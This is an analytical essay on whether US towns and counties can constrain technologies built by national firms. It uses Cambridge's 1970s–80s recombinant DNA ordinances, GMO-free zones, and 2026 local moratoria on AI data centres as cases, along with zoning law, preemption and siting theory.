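# Can local and municipal action constrain a technology built by national firms? Evidence from recombinant DNA rules, GMO-free zones and data-centre disputes

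## What local governments can regulate, and what would count as constraining a technology

Local governments in the United States (towns, cities, townships and counties) regulate land use, building and public health within their borders. Several times in the past fifty years they have applied these powers to technologies that large firms and universities were developing for a much wider market. In the 1970s Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated laboratories that worked with recombinant DNA (rDNA), which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. From 2004 a few American counties banned genetically modified (GM) crops. Regions in Europe declared themselves free of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), though some of these declarations had no legal force. The 2026 dispute is about data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of computers, some of which train and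 run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 local restrictions on data centres in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. But the companies behind the data centres, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, do not depend on any one county and build wherever a local government allows it. The count therefore does not show whether AI companies have less computing capacity than they would have had without the restrictions.

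### Where local power comes from

Each American state holds the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, and delegates parts of it to local governments. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local pauses on infrastructure, describes a chain of authority that runs from the state's police power, through a state statute or constitutional provision, to the local ordinance. If any link is missing, the ordinance is void.

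A state can also take back the powers it gives its cities. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), which upheld Pennsylvania's merger of the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh although most of Allegheny's voters had opposed it. According to the official summary of the ruling, cities are "at all times wholly under" the state's "legislative control".

States differ in how much power they give local governments. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant necessarily implies and those essential to the locality's purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the locality. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, by Bommarito's count, and many mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule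 but townships do not. A locality's legal powers can matter more than the strength of local feeling. Loudoun County, Virginia, is the largest data-centre market in the world, but Virginia applies Dillon's Rule strictly, and the county concluded that it could not lawfully halt applications. Instead, it took the slower route of requiring special approval for each new data centre.

Zoning, the local rules on what owners may build or do on which land, is the most important tool for data centres. It allows some uses "by right", without discretionary approval, and leaves conditional uses for a local body to decide case by case. Courts usually defer to these decisions, but a government must first have the power to zone, which Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally lack. Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium on data centres in May 2026. A developer sued for $100 million, and the commissioners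 rescinded the moratorium about three weeks after adopting it (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026; *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale).

Zoning is only the first of many permissions a builder needs from a county. DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended decisions on data centres for 100 days in 2025, and its resolution gives a fair list of these permissions. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* quotes it: special land use permits, rezonings, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licences and certificates of occupancy.

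Public health rules reach further than zoning because they can govern what people do inside a building. The clearest test is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). Arthur D. Little, a research contractor, was testing small quantities of chemical warfare agents for the Department of Defense in a Cambridge laboratory that met every federal and state standard. The city's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five such agents. The court upheld the ban even though it affected only one company, which held a federal contract. It did so partly because it saw nothing to suggest that the ban would have more than a "speculative and indirect impact" on national defence.

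Local governments can also use utility connections and tax incentives to constrain data centres, but these powers are weaker or partly controlled by others. A town that owns its water or electricity utility can set terms for connecting a large customer, but most electricity comes from companies that state commissions regulate. A pause on new data-centre connections to AEP Ohio's grid, which lasted until July 2025 according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, therefore worked through a utility rather than a town council. Local governments have more control over tax incentives. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided in 2026 that city leaders must obtain public approval before granting them to large developments, according to Construction Owners' *Cities Face Limits on Data Center Control* (2026). Withholding a subsidy makes a project more expensive but does not forbid it.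 Local governments can also gain revenue from data centres, which generate almost half of Loudoun County's property tax revenue, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

### Moratorium, preemption and vested rights

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, or to new permits for it, usually while officials write rules. Eagan, Minnesota, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium on data-centre development in February 2026.

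Whether a moratorium is temporary matters legally. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a building moratorium around Lake Tahoe, which had lasted about 32 months, did not automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners, but it warned that pauses of more than a year deserve special scepticism. Bommarito reports that courts that have considered the matter have held moratoria invalid where the government failed to carry out the studies it had promised. A permanent ban has to go through the full procedure for changing the zoning code and faces different constitutional tests. Bommarito thinks that electricity demand, noise, water use for cooling and exhaust from backup diesel generators would justify singling out data centres, but these are physical grounds, unrelated to what the computers calculate. A council that openly paused data centres to slow AI, with no planning study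 under way, would probably be giving the developer's lawyers their best argument.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. In 2025 West Virginia barred its counties and municipalities from limiting "in any way" the data centres that the state certifies. The statute, *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, exempts those sites from local zoning, noise and lighting rules, even in cities with home-rule powers. By contrast, MultiState notes that President Trump's executive order of July 2025 speeds up federal permits for large data centres but leaves state and local zoning in place.

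A developer who has got far enough before the rules change has a vested right to build under the old ones. *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a note by the law firm Vorys, reports that states set different thresholds for this. Some require only a complete application, others an issued permit, and others both an approval and substantial spending in reliance on it. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer has sued, arguing that a county zoning permit gave it the right to build a 750-megawatt data centre and that a later moratorium cannot remove that right. A restriction adopted after a permit is issued may therefore bind every future applicant but not the project that provoked it.

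### What each technology needs from a place

An rDNA laboratory is small, and a city can regulate it through the things it needs: a building with suitable ventilation and drains, a sewer connection, a way to dispose of biological waste and, where the city requires one, a permit. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the city's first ordinance, requires every user of rDNA to renew a permit annually, follow the federal research guidelines even if the federal government abandons them, admit inspectors, and submit a safety manual and a waste programme for review. The city can fine an offender $300 per violation per day and, in an emergency, close a laboratory without a prior hearing. It bans work that requires the highest of the four federal containment levels. Although the universities that supplied the scientists could not move, a laboratory could avoid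 these rules by relocating a few miles away.

A seed company engineers GM crops in a laboratory, which may be on another continent, and sells the seed to farmers, who grow it in many open fields. A county that bans planting can regulate the growers and field trials inside its borders but not the laboratory, and it usually contains a tiny share of the land on which the crop grows. Neighbours also have a stake, because pollen and stray seed travel from open fields, and a farmer who sells organic produce can lose buyers if they find GM traces in it.

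Few other buildings need as much land, electricity and water as AI data centres. Hyperscale centres, the largest class, often cover more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict them. The proposed site in Hill County covered more than 800 acres and had a planned capacity of 1,235 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The developer had to secure the land and then get planning approvals from the Texas grid operator. It told the court that missing one round of the grid's planning process could delay it by a year or more. Developers may also need environmental permits, power purchase contracts and tax agreements, according to a National Law Review article on Michigan.

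So many requirements give a locality many ways to put pressure on a developer, and delay is expensive once the developer has committed money to a site. Before then, the locality has little leverage. People who use an AI model don't need to live near the computers that run it, and Miklian describes data-centre locations as much more interchangeable than those of most large projects. A county may therefore have considerable power over one site but almost none over where the company looks next.

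### Four levels of effect

People who say that local action "works" may mean any of four things:

1. Adoption: a local government adopts a rule.
2. Project effect: a particular project stops, slips or changes.
3. Industry effect: the industry's total output grows more slowly than it would have done.
4. Change in higher law: a state or national government changes its law.

Effects on projects need to be divided further, because a delay is much less serious than a cancellation. Miklian separates delay, permanent prevention and approval on changed terms, and asks for different records to verify each. To show delay, a researcher needs dated milestones and comparable projects. Permanent prevention takes longer to establish, since a developer who withdraws may file again months later. Miklian treats whether a restriction legally covers the project as a separate question.

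A local restriction may not constrain the technology it covers. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications for data centres and battery storage, but exempted a data centre by the company Nebius that was already under review. The pause would count as a restriction, yet it did nothing for people who wanted to stop the Nebius project. If the city had refused the project, Nebius could still have put the same computers in another county, a result known as displacement, and the industry's total capacity would not have changed. An industry may even grow rapidly under a strict local rule. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's strict ordinance ended up anchoring the biotechnology industry in the city.

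Higher law is hard to rank on this list because it can either restrict a technology or remove local power to restrict it. Jackson and Bernard (2026) note in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* that New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on permits for hyperscale data centres in July 2026, after a growing number of local pauses around the country. West Virginia, by contrast, removed the local veto. The local pauses may have influenced New York's decision, but the sequence alone does not prove it.

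Adoption is the easiest of the four to establish because ordinances are public documents. Statutes and executive orders are equally firm evidence that higher law has changed, but they seldom show why. Votes and surveys measure how many people oppose a technology or a building, which helps explain adoption but is weak evidence about construction.

Case reports give the most detailed evidence of project effects because they can trace a refusal from the first hearing to the withdrawn application. However, they over-represent dramatic disputes and often stop before the developer's next move. Statistical studies correct for some of this by comparing many projects, with and without restrictions, that companies announced at about the same time. But a restricted project may have failed because it was already short of money or grid capacity, which can make the restriction's effect hard to isolate.

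Effects on the industry are the hardest to show, because they must be measured against what would have happened without local action. Counts of blocked or delayed projects reveal little about these effects unless they are compared with everything the industry built in the same period, including projects that moved elsewhere. Comparisons between places can show whether GM planting differs where a ban exists, but counties that ban a crop may have hardly grown it beforehand. Archival history can trace what became of biotechnology in Cambridge over fifty years, but not what would have happened if the city had not regulated its laboratories. Theory cannot establish what happened, but it can specify when a firm's freedom to leave should weaken a town's bargaining position and when it should make no difference.

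## Theory: what a town can expect when it faces a firm that can build elsewhere

A firm that can build in any of several towns has an advantage over each of them. Social scientists have argued since the 1970s about how large that advantage is and what could remove it. Their theories conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different stages of a project: before the public hears of it, after the public does, and after the firm has spent its money.

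### Why local governments usually want the investment

In *City Limits and the Study of Urban Politics*, the opening chapter of *City Limits*, Peterson (1981) objects to treating cities as small nations. Unlike a nation, a city cannot impose tariffs, control imports or keep outsiders from entering, so businesses and residents can leave whenever another city suits them better. Peterson therefore explains a city's policies mainly by its place in the wider economy and less by who wins its internal struggles. On this theory, local governments compete for projects that enlarge the tax base and seldom impose strict rules on a mobile firm, which could take its revenue elsewhere.

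The theory also explains why some subjects never reach a council's agenda. Peterson points out that no American city seriously prepared to defend itself against a Soviet attack, because defence was the national government's job. By the same reasoning, we would expect councils to argue about a data centre's noise, water and taxes, and to leave the pace of AI development to the federal government.

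Molotch (1976), in *The City as a Growth Machine*, looks instead at who gains inside the city. Landowners, developers, mortgage bankers and local newspapers all profit when people use land more intensively, and they dominate local politics because they have the most at stake. Their main public argument is that growth creates jobs. Molotch replies that local growth only "distributes jobs", since the country builds roughly the same number of factories each year wherever they go. About half of the 25 American metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1960s had above-average unemployment in 1970. By the same logic, opponents of growth who keep a factory out of their town do not reduce the number built nationally.

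If Molotch is right, restrictions should be most common where few local people profit from the land. Miklian cites a study by the sociologist Fedor Dokshin (2016) that fits this prediction. In New York, residents were more likely to win a local fracking ban if they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners in the town stood to earn money from gas leases. A growth coalition can promise less from a data centre than from a factory because data centres employ few people once built, although the tax revenue can be very large, as in Loudoun County.

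### What publicity and sunk money change

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) concludes that business loses influence over an issue as the public comes to care about it. When few people are paying attention, politicians defer to managers' expertise and settle matters in private. Culpepper's evidence came from rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, which are very different from county zoning, but Miklian finds a similar pattern in data-centre development, where companies choose sites and negotiate incentives confidentially. In Oregon, companies and officials settled tax breaks, utility arrangements and land use as parts of one process, so a project could look already decided by the time of the planning hearing.

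A firm can still win when a dispute becomes public. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes how Swiss business associations openly fought a proposed inheritance tax, said it would kill small and medium-sized companies, and helped to turn public opinion against it. Businesses do worse when they are divided. When the British government decided to restructure the large banks after the financial crisis, each bank defended its own position, and the government could play one off against another.

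In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a multinational company loses bargaining power to the host government once it has invested, a shift he called the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, the company can choose among countries and obtain generous terms. Afterwards it cannot move its mine or factory, so the government can demand more.

American land-use law interrupts this shift in power, because a permit can give the developer a vested right to build at about the moment the project becomes hard to move. A town's best opportunity therefore probably comes after the developer has paid for land and engineering work but before it has its permit. Even then, the money already spent may make the developer more stubborn. Miklian notes that Google's proposed data centre in Luxembourg remained suspended for years while the company kept its options open.

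### Why a threat to leave can fail

A firm's threat to leave works only on people who would be hurt if it left. Suppose a data centre would improve a town's budget by $5 million a year. A mayor who cares mainly about the budget may grant concessions worth almost that much to keep the firm. A resident who expects more harm than benefit from the data centre would prefer the firm to leave, so the threat gives that resident no reason to concede anything. Miklian makes this argument about data centres, saying that the usual theory assumes the people deciding want the investment in principle and are negotiating the terms.

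In *Who Rules America?*, Domhoff describes the main battle in cities as one between coalitions that want higher rents from land and neighbourhoods that defend its "use values", meaning its worth to the people who live there. But not every opponent of a project wants to stop it. Some want time to study it and others want better terms, and a firm's threat to build elsewhere still works on anyone who would accept the project if the terms improved.

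A firm can also win a town's consent if it can credibly threaten to build just across the county line. Suppose a data centre would do residents 10 units of harm through noise, traffic and higher electricity bills, and bring them 8 units of benefit in tax revenue. They would refuse it because they would lose 2 units overall. But if the neighbouring county would take it instead, and 3 units of harm would cross the border with no revenue to offset them, residents would lose less by hosting it themselves.

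A firm can also try to change what residents want by offering them compensation. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983), in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, consider a neighbour who will lose 10 units if a project goes ahead. If the firm offers no compensation, negotiating can lead only to the same two outcomes as fighting (the project is built or it isn't), and it may signal weakness, so the neighbour fights. If negotiating might bring compensation worth 13, the neighbour has a reason to talk, because they could end up 3 units better off. The firm's threat to leave would then matter again, because the neighbour would lose that gain if it left. O'Hare and colleagues doubt that money would sway people who oppose a project on principle, such as opponents of nuclear power, because accepting it would look like selling the principle.

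### Fifty places that usually refuse

So far the firm has faced one town. Suppose instead that fifty places could host a facility and that each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all fifty refuse is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the probability that at least one accepts is about 99.5%.

A firm that needs one site is almost certain to find it. The search may be slow if the firm tries one place at a time, which would take about ten applications on average, but it can apply to several at once. The refusal rate would have to reach 98.6% before the firm had an even chance of finding nowhere to build.

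An industry that needs twenty sites is much less likely to find them all. The expected number of acceptances is five (50 × 0.1), and the chance of getting at least twenty is about one in 42 million. Each town behaves exactly as before, and none of them needs to intend any effect on the industry.

Small refusals added up in New England, where developers failed thirteen times in about ten years to build an oil refinery. O'Hare and colleagues argue that no single failure explains the region's lack of significant refining capacity. They think neighbours often prevail because they are easy to find, know one another and stand to lose a lot, while the beneficiaries are scattered and each gain only a little. O'Hare had already warned in *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977) that, without compensation, opponents could block a useful project at every possible site. The refinery failures were all in one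 region, so they do not show that the United States as a whole refined less oil.

The arithmetic is sensitive to its assumptions. An industry's expected capacity is the number of suitable places times the share that accept times the capacity each accepting place provides. The table shows results for different values of these quantities, for an industry that needs the capacity of twenty ordinary sites.

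| Assumption | Expected capacity, in ordinary sites | Chance that at least one place accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty places each refuse independently with probability 0.9 | 5 | 99.5% |
| The fifty form ten groups of five, and each group decides as one | 5 | 65% |
| Refusals spread until each place refuses with probability 0.98 | 1 | 64% |
| Each campus is four times as large | 20 | 99.5% |
| Campuses are four times as large, but only thirty places can host one | 12 | 96% |
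| Thirty foreign sites become available, each refusing with probability 0.5 | 20 | almost 100% |
| Compensation lowers the refusal probability to 0.6 | 20 | almost 100% |
| States override any refusal in seventeen of the fifty places | 20.3 | 100% |

If five neighbouring counties always decide alike, a single firm is much more likely to find no site, but the expected number of acceptances across the industry is still five. The industry's chance of getting all twenty sites even rises, to about 1.3%, because acceptances now come in blocks too. The industry loses sites only when one county's refusal makes the next county more likely to refuse than it was before. Miklian's data are consistent with some spread of this kind, though the estimates are imprecise.

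Developers can make up for many refusals by building larger campuses in the places that accept them, since five campuses with four times the ordinary capacity provide as much as twenty ordinary ones. But a campus as large as the one proposed in Hill County needs a very large power supply, which fewer places can offer, so building bigger to reduce the number of permissions needed may also limit the choice of sites.

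### When refusals could limit an industry

The first condition is that suitable sites are scarce. The United States has 3,222 counties and county equivalents. If every one could host a data centre and 90% refused, about 322 would still accept. The refusal rate would have to exceed 99.4% to leave fewer than twenty. Developers actually have far fewer options, because they need land, fibre-optic cables and above all electricity. How much local refusals can constrain them therefore depends largely on how many places can supply enough electricity.

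Sites are scarcest when a project depends on an asset that cannot move. A company barred from drilling for gas beneath a New York town cannot extract that gas from Ohio. Universities are nearly as fixed, and a firm may tolerate strict local rules to be close to one. This is perhaps part of why Biogen, an early biotechnology company, chose Cambridge. Data centres have no equivalent tie to one place. The closest is their need for a large grid connection, but a company with enough money and time can add power supply elsewhere.

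Refusals must also be common, and they must either spread or stay common when firms improve their offers. In 1976 Molotch speculated that if growth coalitions lost power in many places at once, businesses would find their threat to go elsewhere less effective and would have to "make do with local policies". He conceded that the historical record gave little reason to expect citizens' movements to last. Molotch and Logan, in *Tensions in the Growth Machine*, also describe companies responding to local resistance by making their branch managers politically active and giving more money to election campaigns.

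Finally, higher governments must be unwilling to override the refusals, and firms must lack good sites abroad. A state legislature can undo dozens of local decisions with one statute, and an American county has no say over what a company builds in another country. These last requirements seem the hardest for a local movement to meet, because firms that run short of sites have more reason to lobby the state and look overseas.

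### Where the refused project goes

The usual objection to local refusals is that they move a burden to people less able to resist it. *“Underburdened” Communities*, a California Law Review article, says of rubbish: "There is no away. There are only places." Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, report that people in siting disputes expect the facility to go to the community with the least resistance or the fewest political resources. Laws and Susskind think this expectation has some basis. The antigrowth movements Molotch described were strongest in university cities with a leisured middle class, which supports the objection.

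In the fifty-places example, if the twenty-five richer places each refuse with probability 0.98 and the twenty-five poorer ones with probability 0.82, the average refusal rate is still 0.9 and the expected number of acceptances is still five, but nine in ten of the expected acceptances come from the poorer places. Compensation could make this imbalance worse. O'Hare proposed auctions in which communities would name the payment they wanted for hosting a facility, and a poor town would probably name a lower price than a rich one.

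Opponents of waste sites have faced this objection. Residents of eastern Tennessee blocked several very large landfills, and HfE Observatories, an environmental humanities network, concedes that they may just have shifted the rubbish to poor people elsewhere. But their organisation, whose members were mostly white and working class, also sought out African American activists who were fighting landfills in the west of the state. If the next community is organised too, the developer has fewer places where it can easily build.

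The "Not-In-Anybody's-Backyard" movement took this idea to its conclusion. Its supporters, as Laws and Susskind describe them, wanted local groups to block waste facilities everywhere, so that a shortage of disposal capacity would push industry to produce less waste. The strategy fits data centres less well. A shortage of computing capacity would reward companies for designing more efficient chips and AI models, and someone who wanted to slow AI's progress would not welcome that response as the waste campaigners would have welcomed cleaner factories.

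Displacement can also be partial, depending on how much room is left in the places that accept projects. While those places have room, a refused project can move in full, and the industry loses only time and money. Once they are full, each further refusal reduces what the industry can build.

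## The historical record: recombinant DNA rules in Cambridge and Greater Boston

Cambridge began to regulate rDNA in 1976, when it was dealing with Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but four years later it was dealing with biotechnology companies, which, unlike the universities, could leave. The unusually good records of both episodes include the ordinance, the city manager's letter setting up a citizens' review board, and internal papers of Biogen, the first biotechnology company to choose a site in the city.

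### Harvard's laboratory and the moratorium

Biologists were the first to warn about recombinant DNA. In 1974 many of them agreed to put off experiments that might create dangerous microbes, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to work out how to do the research safely. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money but not private companies.

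The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. P1 had almost no physical barriers. At P3, a laboratory had to control who came in and keep at least its work cabinets at negative pressure, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 added airlocks, showers and changes of clothing for staff, and decontamination of waste and exhaust air, according to *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. The guidelines also relied on biological containment, using microbes unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

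Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in its biology building. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history based on company and city archives, reports that Harvard announced a public meeting about the laboratory in a local newspaper's classifieds, without mentioning rDNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and city councillor Barbara Ackermann attended one of the university's own meetings about it. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

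Vellucci had built a career on fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to make a car park. Scientists had discussed rDNA as a danger to laboratory workers or to the whole world, but Vellucci asked what it might do to people living near the laboratories, and whether it belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. At the hearings he talked about the sewers, which overflowed into the river where he had fished as a boy. His focus on local residents made rDNA a matter of public health, and Massachusetts towns already had broad powers to stop anything that might cause sickness.

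The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci wanted a two-year ban on moderate- and high-risk experiments, according to Eisendrath (1977), who covered the dispute for the Associated Press. At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium instead. It extended the moratorium by three months in September and by another 30 days in January 1977, so the halt lasted about seven months.

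Evidence from the time indicates that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, the riskier classes, although Scheffler describes a halt to all rDNA work in the city. Science for the People, which wanted a much broader halt, complained that autumn that the council had stopped only those two classes and that lower-risk research was continuing at both universities. Eisendrath's report gives the same scope, and the city manager later asked the review board to consider only P3 research.

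Ann Arbor, Michigan, had the first large public debate about rDNA, in the spring of 1976. Scheffler credits the city with the first municipal attempt to regulate the research, but the University of Michigan made the decision. *Two Ways To End The World*, an article from the time, reported that the university's regents approved the research by six votes to one on 21 May. When critics took the matter to the city council, Mayor Albert Wheeler, a microbiologist at the university, found that their motion would lose and quietly tabled it. Wheeler was still drafting an ordinance in May 1977, three months after Cambridge had passed one, according to *Wheeler to ask DNA curbs* (Warner, 1977).

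### The citizens' board and the 1977 ordinance

Cambridge set up its review board in August 1976, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained the design in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Sullivan had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the council was acting in response to a disagreement among scientists and he doubted he could find any who had not taken a side. Instead he chose residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who became chair. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, a social scientist who later wrote a history of the controversy.

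The board ran itself like a court and put the burden of proof on the researchers, who had to show that their work was safe for the city beyond reasonable doubt. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In comments included in Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), Krimsky wrote that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and extrapolation from very little data.

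The board nevertheless recommended that P3 research go ahead under extra conditions. It did not address the ethics of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its remit. The board also claimed in its report that the possible loss of grants or good researchers had never been an issue in its deliberations, because its members came from outside science. If so, the universities could have gained little by warning that their scientists would leave.

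On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, and filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed the research. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. It also went further than the guidelines in several ways:

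- It banned experiments that NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 work with "EK2" biological containment, which ruled out all P4 work. EK2 meant using a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.
- Every P3 experiment had to use EK2 organisms.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics and try to detect whether the microbes were surviving in workers' bodies.
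- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, researchers in Cambridge still needed the committee's approval.
- Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The EK2 rule was the most contentious. Matthew Meselson, chair of Harvard's biochemistry department, thought it strict enough for P4 experiments and doubted that any of the other twelve NIH-funded research sites followed it. Hayes replied that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher" and said the idea had come from a University of Michigan study. Dalton reported both views in *DNA, Eventually*. The ban on P4 work did not affect Harvard's planned laboratory, which was P3.

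### What the rules cost researchers

The moratorium probably delayed very little work. MIT's P3 laboratories had been ready only since late December 1976, about six weeks before the council passed the ordinance, and Harvard did not expect to finish its own until June, according to The Harvard Crimson. The moratorium therefore delayed Harvard's work only if the dispute slowed construction.

The ordinance was a more lasting burden. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the ordinance banned experiments he wanted to do and that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere, but he thought that if organisms safe enough for the work did not exist, the rule gave scientists a reason to create them.

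Some research moved away. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, although the immediate reason was that Harvard's P3 laboratory was unfinished. The Cambridge rules more clearly displaced the work of Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders. He feared that the rules would delay his laboratory, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. Ackermann had expected something like this, saying on the night of the vote that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

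Enforcement was also weaker than the text of the ordinance suggests. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that in December 1977 the biohazards committee was still taking advice on how to monitor research. By spring 1979 it had lost so many members that its chair warned there would be no properly constituted committee left to enforce the rules. Scheffler also found that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the rDNA rules by mistake. Hardly anyone noticed the repeal, perhaps because the universities still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their grants.

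### Biogen bargains for a rule

Biogen's founders created the company in Geneva in 1978 and spread its laboratories across several countries, partly so that no single city or government could stop its work. When the company looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit what it could do there. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference" and that the company could go elsewhere in the United States.

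Biogen's internal papers give a different impression. Its American scientific advisers told their European colleagues that being near MIT or Harvard was key, which in practice meant Cambridge. The executive in charge of finance had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns about the work. The only plausible alternative was ten minutes' drive away. The executive wrote that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but that the battle there "has been fought", while the surrounding towns remained uncertain.

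The city manager revived the biohazards committee and told it to negotiate guidelines with Biogen, not to obstruct the company. The old ordinance had been written for research that used less than ten litres of bacterial culture at a time, and Biogen would need at least ten times as much to make drugs even on a trial scale. Residents of East Cambridge were frightened. The review board discovered that sewage from many buildings around the site ran through wooden pipes that were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it and to pay towards health monitoring and inspections.

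Biogen refused to have its permit publicly reviewed every year, because the city could then withdraw permission after the company had spent millions of dollars on the building. Vernon had described this loss of bargaining power in the case of multinational companies.

In April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. It allowed large-scale work under the NIH guidelines, with annual inspections, and required the firms to pay for a professional enforcement staff (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Biogen had helped to shape the ordinance, and its president said that it held "no surprises".

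The city did gain from the bargain, because no federal law required companies to follow the NIH guidelines. It is less clear how much the bargain changed their behaviour, because Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reported that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily.

The agreement survived an accident in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was seeking approval for a pilot factory. The company's president took water samples from sewers near the laboratory. The factory opened the following year, and Vellucci said at the ribbon-cutting that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

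### Genetics Institute and the towns without rules

The experience of another early company, Genetics Institute, shows why Biogen worried about Cambridge's neighbours. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist who had clashed with Vellucci in 1976, founded it with colleagues who wanted a laboratory within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. In late 1980 they chose a former silversmith's building in Somerville, which had no rDNA ordinance because no university laboratories there did rDNA work.

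Genetics Institute approached the city tactlessly. In a letter, it blamed earlier fears about rDNA on left-wing radicals and publicity-seeking conservatives, and Ptashne said he was willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a hearing in January 1981. Afterwards the mayor and an alderman handed out a draft ordinance that would have banned P3 as well as P4 work (The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*). The company gave up on the site within weeks.

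It next tried to lease space from a hospital beside Mission Hill, a working-class part of Boston. Residents there already knew how to organise, having spent years fighting a diesel power station planned for the same medical district. Hundreds attended hearings on an ordinance proposed by Raymond Flynn, a city councillor. A neighbourhood committee wanted Boston to monitor the sewers of every rDNA laboratory and to keep commercial firms out until they fully complied. After heavy lobbying by the city's biomedical researchers, the final rules of 1981 were much closer to those in Cambridge.

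Genetics Institute opened a laboratory in Boston, but the building had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge. Its chief executive later recalled a private meeting with Mayor Vellucci before the vote on the new site. By this account, Vellucci wanted the jobs and taxes but warned, "I'm going to roast you" at the public hearing for political reasons.

Opposition in Somerville therefore displaced a project without reducing what the industry built. The company settled a few miles away in the city with established rules, whereas Somerville had none. A town without rules was riskier for a developer because residents could still demand anything, including a ban.

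### Local power survives, and the industry adopts it

In March 1978 a House committee approved a bill that would have replaced local rDNA rules with a federal standard (Chira, in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*), but it never became law. Local governments remained free to regulate largely because the federal government did not act.

Even so, officials in Boston and Somerville were unsure whether they had the power to regulate rDNA. The Arthur D. Little case of 1985 settled much of this doubt, although it concerned chemical warfare agents. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that federal law did not preempt a stricter local health regulation, and that a health authority did not have to state its reasons for adopting one. Scheffler notes that the company's lawsuit, meant to free it from a city's control, instead strengthened the legal basis of every local rDNA rule in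 the state. The ruling came too late to influence Biogen or Genetics Institute.

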